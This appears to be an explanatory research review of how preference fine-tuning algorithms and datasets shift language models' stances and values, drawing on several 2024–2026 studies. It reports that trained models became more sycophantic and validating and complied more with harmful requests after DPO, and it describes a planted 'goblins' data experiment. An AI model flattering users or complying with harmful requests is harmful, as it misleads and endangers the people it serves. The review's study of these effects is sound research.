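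The result also applies only to stances on these topics. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in an Olmo 3 model rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

### Preference fine-tuning on contrasting pairs

To test whether better data would change the outcome, Bhatia and colleagues selected 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts related to the eleven topics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that rarely refused such requests, answered each prompt twice, once instructed to strongly support a given value and once to oppose it. For example, when asked what we can do to fight climate change, it listed strategies in the supporting answer and warned about job losses and higher living costs in the opposing one. The researchers read 100 pairs and found that the answers followed the instructions.

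They then made two datasets from the same texts, with the supporting answer always chosen in the first and the opposing answer always chosen in the second. Because the prompts, the writer and the wording are identical in both datasets, any difference in stance between the resulting models must come from the labels or from chance differences between training runs.

The table shows how much the favoured stance rose in Llama 3B after SFT on WildChat. For supporting labels this is the change in support, and for opposing labels it is the change in opposition.

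| Topic | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change | Opposition | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The DPO results give the clearest evidence about the effect of data. Training on UltraFeedback raised support for abortion by 0.07. Training on the contrasting pairs, with the same learning rate, β and number of passes but fewer than a sixth as many pairs, raised support by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90, depending on the labels. The training didn't seem to break the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 4B scored about 70% after SFT on Alpaca and between 67% and 70% after each kind of preference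 fine-tuning.

The abortion result also shows that DPO's penalty does little to prevent large shifts in stance. Opposition rose by 0.90, so its odds increased at least 361-fold (the increase from 5% to 95%). At the experiment's β of 0.1, the closed-form optimum produces such an increase when the opposing stance has a reward advantage of about 0.6. Under Bradley-Terry, this means people prefer that stance only about 64% of the time.

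### Topics on which the labels and the judge disagree

For some topics, GPT-4o's judging criterion didn't match the contrast in the pairs. On family, the supporting answers favoured non-traditional relationships and the opposing ones favoured traditional family structures. But GPT-4o judged whether a response supported "family and relationship values", and an argument for traditional families could easily count as support. In the WildChat-trained Llama, DPO with opposing labels raised support by 0.18 and opposition by 0.20.

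On racism, DPO moved measured support in the opposite direction from the chosen answers. Measured support for racism rose by 0.18 when the chosen answers opposed it and fell by 0.07 when they supported it. Perhaps GPT-4o sometimes labelled a response "support" because the response supported action against racism, or perhaps Qwen2.5 avoided writing openly racist answers despite its instructions. In either case, the numbers for this topic are weak evidence of what the model learned.

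The list of instructions also seems to contain a misprint. For climate change, it gives "support climate change action" as both the supporting and the opposing value. The sample answers take opposite sides, so the mistake probably affects only the printed list.

Problems like these probably make DPO's effect look smaller than it was. They don't undermine the finding that contrasting pairs can move a model's stances, which is clearest on topics such as abortion, where the contrast in the pairs matches the judge's question.

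### The starting model changes the picture

The paper's main text describes PPO as largely preserving the values learned during SFT, DPO as amplifying the chosen stance, and SimPO as somewhere in between. The appendix tables fit this description less neatly. The numbers below are the changes in the favoured stance, averaged over all eleven topics.

| SFT model | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
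|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Opposition | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca, printed for both models | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca, printed for both models | Opposition | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The last row doesn't fit the general claim about PPO. Starting from an Alpaca-trained model, PPO with opposing labels raised opposition to climate action by 0.42, to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54, and to religion by 0.50. It moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the eleven topics.

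It isn't clear which model showed the large PPO changes. All 198 drift magnitudes match to two decimal places in the appendix tables for the Alpaca-trained Llama 3B and the Alpaca-trained Qwen 4B, though the drift times differ. Two models from different families would not produce identical magnitudes by chance, so one set was probably copied into the wrong table. Until someone corrects the tables, the large PPO changes are evidence about only one of the two models.

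If the changes are real, PPO's effect depends heavily on the model it starts from, possibly because PPO can directly reinforce only what the model already writes. A model trained on WildChat gives mostly neutral answers on many of these topics, so it may rarely produce an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly. An Alpaca-trained model takes sides more readily and may sometimes oppose. The increase under supporting labels may also be small because the Alpaca-trained model already leaned towards support, which left less room to increase it.

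The evidence on DPO is mixed too. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it strongly reinforces stances the SFT model already leans towards and only partly shifts the others. Qwen trained on WildChat fits this, with an average change of 0.44 under supporting labels and 0.23 under opposing ones. Llama trained on WildChat doesn't, since opposing labels had the larger average effect. For immigration, the paper's text gives 0.46 as the change in *support* under opposing labels, but its table lists 0.46 as the change in *opposition*.

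The paper attributes the pattern to DPO's gradient being strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability. This isn't true at the start of training, when the gradient's weighting factor is one half for every pair. A stance that starts with a higher probability might gain more for a simpler reason, which is that the same multiplication of odds can add more percentage points. If training multiplies the odds by ten, a stance at 5% rises to about 34%, while one at 30% rises to about 81%.

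### Different learning rates

A more basic problem with the comparison between algorithms is that the paper lists a learning rate twenty times higher for DPO than for the other two. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.

| | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 3 | 3 |

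Bhatia and colleagues took their DPO and SimPO settings from earlier papers on each method. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods as people use them, but it can't show whether the difference comes from the objective or the step size.

With 9,453 pairs, a batch size of 32 and three passes, a run lasts about 886 steps. If the amount a model changes were proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, a full SimPO run would change it as much as about 44 steps of DPO. This estimate is crude because the two losses have different gradients, but the drift times also suggest that SimPO had not finished. For the WildChat-trained Llama under supporting labels, the table lists SimPO drift times of 0.90 for support for abortion and 1.00 for support for immigration, so support for immigration was still changing at the end of the run. The corresponding DPO times are 0.56 and 0.45.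 The main text gives 0.34 for SimPO on immigration, which doesn't match the table.

Step size would also explain why, on immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO raised support more with UltraFeedback than with contrasting pairs whose labels favoured support. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 with UltraFeedback and by 0.05 with the contrasting pairs. For SimPO, the increases were 0.27 and 0.24. If only the value gap mattered, the contrasting pairs should have raised support more. But a run on UltraFeedback lasts about 5,700 steps, more than six times as long as a run on the contrasting pairs, which gives a model that changes slowly more time to change.

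SimPO has no reference model but moved stances much less than DPO did, so a penalty for leaving the reference model can't fully explain why some algorithms preserve values. Bhatia and colleagues suspected the target margin γ, but varying it left the drifts largely unchanged. The low learning rate is the obvious remaining candidate.

The learning rates also affect the claim that SFT matters more than preference fine-tuning. The SFT runs used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is forty times the rate for PPO and SimPO but only twice the rate for DPO, so the comparison with DPO is fairer.

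The listed DPO rate might be a misprint. Bhatia and colleagues committed to releasing their code and checkpoints, which would let others check. If all three algorithms used similar rates, much of this objection would disappear, and the differences in the table would be better evidence about the algorithms.

### What β explains

Bhatia and colleagues think PPO preserved the SFT model's stances because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They varied the penalty's weight, β, and found that a large value kept stances near their starting point, while a smaller one allowed larger drifts. This fits their explanation, so the penalty probably has some effect.

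But the β of 0.05 in the main runs is low. At the optimum, a reward advantage of just 0.05 for supporting answers would multiply the odds of support by about 2.7, raising support from 20% to about 40%. The measured change for immigration was zero. The penalty alone can't explain this unless the reward model scored supporting and neutral answers almost the same. Training may instead have stopped well short of the optimum, which is plausible at such a low learning rate. The odds calculation depends on the scale of the rewards, which PPO software often changes.

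The reward model may have been weak. The team trained reward models for a single pass over 9,453 pairs with a batch size of 128, or about 74 updates. The pairs also contrast supporting answers with opposing ones, while many of the WildChat-trained model's answers are neutral. A reward model could learn to tell the two sides apart and still score a summary of both unreliably. The reward would then give PPO little signal to move a neutral model in either direction.

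According to the paper, a smaller β in DPO leads to a smaller drift because the model stays closer to the reference model, and varying β confirmed this. That explanation is wrong, because in the usual derivation a smaller β allows the model to move further from the reference. An unfinished training run might still produce the reported pattern, since DPO's gradient is multiplied by β and a smaller β would mean smaller steps at first with a simple optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels out this scaling, so the effect should be weak in practice.

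### Which further runs would settle the question

The DPO runs show that preference fine-tuning can greatly change a model's stances, in either direction, when the pairs contrast strongly and the labels are consistent. This rules out the strong form of the idea that SFT fixes a model's values, at least for the two smaller models, the ones the detailed tables cover. It also makes the data the most likely reason DPO changed stances so little on UltraFeedback.

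The experiment can't show which property of the data matters, because the contrasting pairs differ from UltraFeedback in several ways. Every prompt is about one of the eleven topics, while such prompts make up only a small part of the ordinary datasets. Every label on a topic favours the same side. One model wrote both answers, so they have fewer differences in style for the model to learn from. The 9,453 prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so they already have ordinary pairs of responses. Training on those original pairs would keep the prompts the same and change only the responses. If the model's stances still barely moved, the cause would be the responses rather than the shortage of relevant prompts. Labelling half of the contrasting pairs in favour of each side would test whether a large value gap has any effect when the net value difference is zero.

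The simplest way to improve the comparison of algorithms would be to try several learning rates for each one on the same pairs and train until the stances stop changing. If PPO and SimPO caught up with DPO, the reported ranking would mostly reflect the learning rates used. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

Matching learning rates isn't enough, because two algorithms can move a model different distances at the same rate. A better comparison would measure each checkpoint's divergence from the SFT model and compare stances at equal divergence. If PPO changed stances less than DPO at the same divergence, more of PPO's divergence would come from changes in something other than values, such as length or tone. If both changed stances equally, the algorithms would differ only in how far they moved the model.

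The algorithms also learned from different responses. PPO used the model's own answers, while DPO and SimPO used text written by Qwen2.5-72B. To remove this difference, researchers could have each SFT model write its own supporting and opposing answers, under the same instructions that Qwen2.5 received, and use these as the pairs for all three algorithms. PPO would still generate new answers during training, so it would help to record how often those answers took the favoured stance. If opposing answers were frequent but the model's stance did not change, that would suggest the reward model or the penalty was the limit. If opposing answers were almost absent, as seems likely after SFT on WildChat, the starting model would be the limit.

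## Retraining on existing pairs sorted by value or behaviour

Bhatia and colleagues changed models' stances by training on pairs of responses that a model had written to contrast. Ordinary datasets may already contain pairs that differ just as clearly on some value but have little effect, either because they are rare or because some labels favour the response that expresses the value and others favour the alternative. To test this, researchers have sorted existing pairs by value, marked the response that expresses the value as the chosen one, and trained models on the result. If a model then changes, the existing responses already contained the necessary contrast, and the usual mix of pairs obscured its effect.

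Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs. In 5,000 of them, one response scores 1 point higher on honesty than the other. In the rest, the two responses are equally honest.

| Pairs used for training | Labels on the 5,000 pairs | Average gap | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | Half favour the more honest response | 0.05 | 0 |
| All 100,000 | All favour the more honest response | 0.05 | 0.05 |
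| Only the 5,000 | All favour the more honest response | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same responses, so relabelling and sorting alone raise the net difference from 0 to 1.

### Fifteen values in four datasets

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) pooled HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They use "value" to mean a trait that a response shows, such as empathy or curiosity, which is closer to character than to political opinion. They used a small Mistral model to list the values in each response. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it, and swapped the labels where necessary so that this response was always the preferred one.

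Their counts from before the swap show how much the original labels cancel out. If a response scores 1 for expressing the value and 0 otherwise, the average gap within each of these subsets is 1. The last column gives the share of 100 sampled examples in which at least one of three human annotators also saw the value.

| Value | In the chosen response | In the rejected response | Net difference | Confirmed by people |
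|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | −0.06 | 38% |
| Honesty | 14,286 | 17,197 | −0.09 | 84% |
| Creativity | 15,570 | 15,209 | +0.01 | 73% |
| Legality | 4,439 | 4,104 | +0.04 | 94% |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | −0.23 | 97% |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | −0.28 | 99% |

Thousands of pairs differ on honesty or legality, yet the original labels favour the response with the value almost as often as the one without it. Some of this balance may come from errors by the Mistral model. If it marked only one of two equally empathetic responses as empathetic, that response would be the chosen one about half the time. People confirmed empathy in just 38% of the examples, so the empathy row is weaker evidence than the honesty and legality rows that the labels split evenly on real differences. The labels most clearly disfavour deception and violence, which fits the audits' finding that ordinary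 pairs contain more information about safety than about most other values.

Arora and colleagues then used DPO to train eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on each subset. In responses to 6,360 prompts on 212 political topics, the models expressed the target value more often than before. The effect was strongest when the researchers also gave the models a standing instruction to express the value. Some of the evidence comes from this combination, so the pairs don't account for all of the effect.

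Training on one value also changed others. Models expressed related values more often, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on any of the 15 values made their language more humanlike and made them more validating and sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. Because these effects appeared with all 15 values, they may come from DPO on these datasets in general. Training on an equal number of unsorted pairs would help to show whether they do. The values are also hard to compare because their subsets range from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

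### Forty-nine values in six datasets

The largest experiment of this kind is in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). It started with 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These values are more specific than the traits in the previous experiment, and include giving honest feedback on creative work when the user hopes for praise, not sharing personal opinions on contested political issues, and avoiding padding.

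The researchers labelled pairs using the method of Buyl and colleagues, with Qwen3.6-27B judging which response better followed a given value. They counted a pair as relevant to the value if the judge's probabilities for the two responses differed by at least 0.5. Of 334,610 pairs from six public datasets, 82.3% were relevant to at least one value. The figure for UltraFeedback was 92.9%, which is surprising given its small stance distances.

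However, a pair qualified if it was relevant to any one of 66 values. If each value separated the responses in only 2.6% of pairs, independently of the other values, about 82% of pairs would still be relevant to at least one. Several of the values also concern manner, such as leaving out needless caveats, so some pairs may have qualified because one response was wordier. The figure shows that responses in ordinary pairs often differ in ways that matter to how an assistant should behave, but it is little evidence of whether they differ on abortion or immigration.

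The team dropped 17 of the 66 values because the public data contained too few relevant pairs. It gave each of the remaining 49 values 4,000 pairs, without using any pair twice, and trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families on one value at a time.

To test the trained models, the researchers generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. For example, a user might ask for a frank opinion of a poem while mentioning that they are grieving, so that honesty conflicts with comfort. Another language model scored how well each answer followed each value. Averaging over a value's scenarios, of which there were about 340, gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. If this score is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the generalisation score is

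$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If alignment rises from 0.4 to 0.7, training has closed 0.3 of the 0.6 gap to perfect alignment, so $G$ is 0.5. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the model has lost a quarter of its alignment, so $G$ is −0.25. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 also gives a $G$ of 0.5, so a high $G$ doesn't always mean a large change in alignment.

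Each of the four models was trained with DPO on the sorted pairs and, separately, with SFT on synthetic examples. Across these eight combinations, the average score on the target value ranged from 0.26 to 0.42. For Qwen3 8B trained with DPO, it was 0.33, which corresponds to a rise of 0.17 in the alignment score. The DPO runs used a standard penalty (β = 0.1) and lasted only about 250 steps. Ordinary pairs, once sorted, can therefore shift a model's values under a standard penalty, at least for values of this kind.

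The same Qwen3 runs also changed the scores on values other than the target, by an average of 0.18 in absolute terms, which is more than half the size of the intended effect. The largest drop was 0.79. Some of these changes must be noise, and some may be general effects of DPO that unsorted pairs would also produce. Still, sorting pairs by one value doesn't isolate that value, because the responses in a pair usually differ in several ways at once.

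The side effects followed a similar pattern in different models, especially those trained with the same algorithm. Liu and colleagues compared the patterns with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.89 between two models trained with DPO, at least 0.87 between two trained with SFT, and 0.58 to 0.69 between a DPO model and an SFT model.

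This might look like evidence that the algorithm decides which other values change, but the two arms of the experiment differ in more than the algorithm:

| | DPO arm | SFT arm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 existing pairs per value | 5,000 synthetic examples per value |
| Starting point | Base model after SFT on value-neutral data | Base model |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Qwen3.6-27B wrote the synthetic examples under instructions to put the target value above everything else, so they probably express the value more strongly than the chosen responses in ordinary pairs. Running SFT on those chosen responses, starting from the same value-neutral model, would compare the algorithms more fairly.

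### Predicting a change from activations

If a preference dataset contains a consistent signal about a value, it should be possible to detect the signal before training. One way is to use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. The calculation has five steps:

1. Feed the starting model some responses that express a value and some that go against it. Subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is the value's direction.
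2. For each preference pair, feed the model the prompt with the chosen response, then the prompt with the rejected response, and average the activations over each response.
3. Subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's.
4. Average these differences over the dataset.
5. Project the average onto the value's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

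In symbols, with $\bar a(y)$ for the average activations on response $y$ and $u_v$ for the direction of value $v$,

$$\text{prediction}_v = \Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar a(y_{w,i}) - \bar a(y_{l,i})\big)\Big]\cdot u_v$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and a dataset had only two pairs, with activation differences of (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3). The average difference is (0.1, 0.2). If the direction for honesty is (1, 0) and the direction for caution is (0, 1), the predictions are 0.1 for honesty and 0.2 for caution. The pairs partly cancel on honesty, so the method predicts a larger increase in caution than in honesty.

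This is the net value difference again, with $\bar a(y)\cdot u_v$ as the score for how strongly a response expresses the value.

Sun and colleagues applied this approach to the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Without doing any training themselves, they ranked values by predicted change, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.741 with the ranking of changes that DPO had actually caused. They also found that a random 1% of a dataset, about 2,600 pairs for Olmo's DPO data, gave similar predictions. If projections on a value typically varied by 1 from pair to pair around an average of 0.02, an average over 2,600 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.02, too large to be useful. The differences that determine the ranking must therefore be larger, relative to the variation between pairs, than in this example.

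But Olmo changed during DPO mostly by refusing less often. A model can express many values, such as respect for intellectual property, by refusing, so these values fall together when it refuses less. Someone who knew only that refusals would fall could have predicted much of the ranking. Sun and colleagues think their method is probably detecting this one simple change. The correlation of 0.741 is good evidence that a dataset's effect on refusal is predictable, but much weaker evidence that its effect on each separate value is.

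They also tested whether opposing examples cancel out. DPO on only the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data made the model less safe than DPO on all of it, and SFT on the safer half of WildChat made the model safer than SFT on the whole dataset. The omitted examples had evidently been limiting the change. However, training on the opposing half of a dataset had a smaller and less predictable effect, so the average of the examples isn't all that matters.

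The starting model may be part of the explanation. The researchers took 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs and trained one model with the original labels and another with every label reversed. Both models saw the same pairs of responses, with the same value gaps, yet the one with reversed labels, which pushed it towards refusing, changed more. Olmo had already learned to refuse during SFT, and this habit seems to have been easier to strengthen with DPO than to undo.

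The method failed on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. It predicted that the model would become safer, because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. The researchers suggest this happened because even the chosen responses were much less safe than those the model would have written on its own. A calculation that compares only the two responses in a pair can't detect this problem. The risk is particularly relevant to off-policy data, where neither response needs to resemble the model's own.

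Liu and colleagues tried to predict side effects, such as how training on honesty would change tact, from the similarity between the two values' directions. The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so values that sound alike don't necessarily change together. The highest correlation possible with this approach was about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric and the effects of training need not be. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so most side effects remain hard to predict.

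The directions also partly predicted whether a model would return to its trained values after a violation. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of these values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked the model to continue. Models returned to their values more often when the directions for those values were similar, with a correlation of 0.43.

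### Checking an R² of 0.9

*Predictive Data Debugging* announces a method for predicting which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken. It was published by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the insides of AI models. Goodfire claims that its predictions match what a model learns with an R² of 0.9, where 1 means that they account for all the variation. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because it is building the method into its Silico platform and invites readers to sign up.

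The company's researchers give the details in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT data for Olmo 3, used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activations into features, and grouped features that tend to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more it occurred in the chosen than in the rejected responses of Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference data. Then they ran DPO on Dolci and measured how much each group's presence in the model's own responses had changed.

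The comparison did produce an R² of 0.9, but this result is narrower than the announcement implies. It covers groups of features across the whole dataset, and the prominent ones concern formatting, standard refusal phrases and an assistant-like tone, not values. It comes from one model, and the team measured the change on prompts that also came from Dolci. When the team predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, R² fell to 0.58. The announcement also opens with a claim about predicting the effects of reinforcement learning, but the experiments used DPO.

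Even so, the result supports the view that the dataset is the limit, at least for broad features of style and tone. With a standard DPO recipe, the model changed roughly in proportion to the differences between chosen and rejected responses. If the penalty for diverging from the reference model had blocked some kinds of change and not others, the model's changes should have matched those differences less closely.

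The researchers also found preferences in Dolci that probably nobody intended. In some pairs, the chosen response goes along with a harmful request presented as fiction, while the rejected one refuses. All four models they tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. They trained the largest on the preference data for Tulu 3 instead of Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

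Other effects appeared only in narrow contexts. Sycophancy hardly changed on general tests, but the model became more likely to praise users who asked grand-sounding, meaningless questions about physics. The groups of prompts behind effects like this often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, so an average over all prompts would not show these effects.

Bhalla and colleagues changed the responses to 5% of the prompts in both the SFT and the DPO data so that the preferred ones mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. The other 95% of pairs didn't counteract this, presumably because neither response in them mentioned goblins. The SFT data also contributed, so the test doesn't show how much effect the altered DPO pairs would have had alone.

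The paper also tested ways of preventing unwanted changes. The most reliable one for safety was to subtract a penalty from a response's reward for each unwanted feature:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign turns the penalty into a reward. Using this method to encourage refusals of harmful requests made them more frequent while keeping much of DPO's improvement in general ability. The method worked less well on narrow behaviours: of the four that the team tried to reduce, only the tendency to invent web links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically significant amount.

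Removing pairs may not be enough if the model has already learned the behaviour during SFT. The researchers filtered out examples of an odd kind of fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more likely to write it. They then found many more of these stories in the SFT data. If other DPO pairs encouraged fan fiction in general, they could have strengthened the tendency learned from those stories.

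### Removing or relabelling the pairs behind a behaviour

Predicting a change from the data doesn't prove that particular pairs cause it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) tested whether suspected pairs caused a change by altering them and retraining the model. Aranguri, of Goodfire, also contributed to the paper on Dolci.

The study used OLMo 2 7B, whose DPO data has 378,341 pairs of responses written by 20 language models and graded by GPT-4o. After DPO, the model was more likely to comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. On 120 such prompts, the SFT model almost never gave a harmful response, while the DPO model did so 7.63% of the time.

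To find the cause, the researchers computed the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless responses to 150 other prompts. They ranked all the DPO pairs by how closely the activation difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched the direction of that average. Many of the top pairs contained a harmful request, with a chosen response that complied and a rejected one that refused. The table shows what happened when they removed 30,000 pairs or swapped their labels, then repeated the DPO stage.

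| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful responses | Score on GSM8K, a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| Remove pairs picked at random | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 2.86% | 72.9% |
| Swap labels on pairs picked at random | 4.96% | 68.5% |
| Swap labels on the top-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 68.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour far more than removing random ones, so those pairs caused much of it. Removing them also did not measurably lower the score on the mathematics test.

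The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret because part of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the right pairs. Swapping random labels reduced harmful responses by about a third. Swapping 7.9% of the labels at random cuts the dataset's net difference on every feature by about 16%, which weakens everything the model learns from DPO, including the harmful behaviour. Mathematics scores fell by about the same amount whichever pairs the researchers swapped.

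Removing a small number of pairs had a large effect. Xiao and Aranguri had a language model rank the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. Removing the top 3,000, less than 1% of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses to 3.48%. Removing the same number by their own ranking cut it only to 5.13%. Their ranking did better than the language model's when they removed 30,000 pairs, and it cost about \$30 to compute instead of \$500.

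Movva and colleagues had already changed how safety affected a reward model's scores by reversing 1,000 labels. This experiment shows a comparable effect on a language model's responses. But it covers only one family of models and one behaviour, again related to refusal, so a few thousand pairs may not have as much influence on a model's political leanings.

### How a small average gap can produce a predictable shift

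These results are consistent with the finding that paired responses usually express similar values. An average gap can be tiny because nearly all pairs have no gap. If 1% of 260,000 pairs differ by 1 on some value and the rest don't differ, the average gap is 0.01. But if the labels on those 2,600 pairs favour the same side, the model still gets well over half as many consistent examples as Liu and colleagues used to shift each of their values. The other pairs lower the average but don't oppose the change, although they may compete for the model's limited capacity to change.

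The audits of HH-RLHF showed that the size of the gap also depends on the value. One consistent difference in refusals can be enough to produce a predictable ranking of more than 200 values, even if the paired responses hardly differ in stance.

A predictable shift can also be small. The rank correlation of 0.741 for Olmo would be the same if every value had changed by a tenth as much, because it depends only on the order of the changes. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far stances moved, while Sun and colleagues predicted which values would move more than others.

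None of these retraining experiments sorted ordinary pairs by the stances their responses take on contested topics. Arora and colleagues tested with political prompts, but measured traits such as empathy in the answers. Researchers could take the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs on abortion or immigration, keep those whose responses take different stances, and relabel them to favour one side. If too few pairs remained to train on, that would support the view that the dataset is the limit. If enough remained and DPO shifted the model's stance, that would mean the pairs already contained a usable contrast, which the original labels or the surrounding data had obscured.

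## Comparisons of algorithms and datasets on general quality

The common claim that preference data matter more than the algorithm rests on studies that mostly measure helpfulness, reasoning or benchmark scores. They seldom measure anything that counts as a value, so they can't show what limits changes in values. But they cover far more datasets than the stance experiment did, and several show that an algorithm's effect depends on the data and the starting model.

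### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

The best-known source of the claim is *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). They started from the SFT version of Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 datasets and with PPO on five of them. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

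They reported that high-quality data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. These gains don't show how much data matter relative to the algorithm, because the 8% is a gain over the SFT model, which had no preference fine-tuning, while the 2.5% is the difference between two algorithms trained on the same data. The two figures also come from different tests.

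The five datasets used with both algorithms allow a fairer comparison. Before preference fine-tuning, the model's average score was 56.8 and its safety score was 91.8.

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
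| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

In this experiment, the dataset mattered more than the algorithm. Changing the dataset moved the average by up to 6.3 points under either algorithm, while changing the algorithm moved it by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

Safety is the measure closest to a value here, and it follows a different pattern. PPO's safety scores were 2.3 points higher than DPO's on average, but this is entirely due to Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), whose voters tend to prefer answers that comply with unsafe requests. Averaged over the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly less safe than DPO. PPO may have been safer on Chatbot Arena because a model that usually answers safely gives it few unsafe answers to reinforce. Training with DPO on Chatbot Arena lowered the model's safety score by 24.5 points but its overall average by only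 2.1, partly because instruction following improved.

Small choices in preparing the data mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. UltraFeedback has an overall score from GPT-4 for each response and separate scores for qualities such as honesty. Building the pairs from the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised the DPO result from 60.3 to 61.0. PPO's average advantage over DPO was also 0.7. The number of pairs mattered little. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, produced almost the same average as HH-RLHF, with 158,530.

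### Tuning and the starting model

At the time, DPO often had the best results in academic comparisons, although companies used PPO for their leading chatbots. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for settings that would improve PPO. In one of their tests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems after SFT, with five attempts at each.

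| PPO settings, each added to those above | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic version with a small batch | 18.0% |
| Rescale the learning signal within each batch | 38.1% |
| Use a much larger batch | 42.3% |
| Let the reference model slowly follow the trained model | 44.4% |

Someone who tried only the basic version would conclude that PPO makes the model much worse. But on HH-RLHF dialogue, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so how much tuning matters depends on the task.

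The last change is relevant to the algorithmic explanation because updating the reference model loosens the penalty, allowing the trained model to move further from its SFT starting point. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference model can keep the trained model too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. The evidence is modest because the gain on introductory problems was only about two percentage points, and it comes from programming tasks.

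With these settings, PPO did better than DPO on dialogue and code. In a direct comparison on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. However, the reported improvements changed PPO's settings but DPO's data and starting model, so the two methods didn't receive the same kind of tuning.

The starting model had a large effect on DPO's results in a safety test. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a forerunner of PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured the share of answers that a separate model judged safe.

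| Starting model | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 55.4% | 99.5% |
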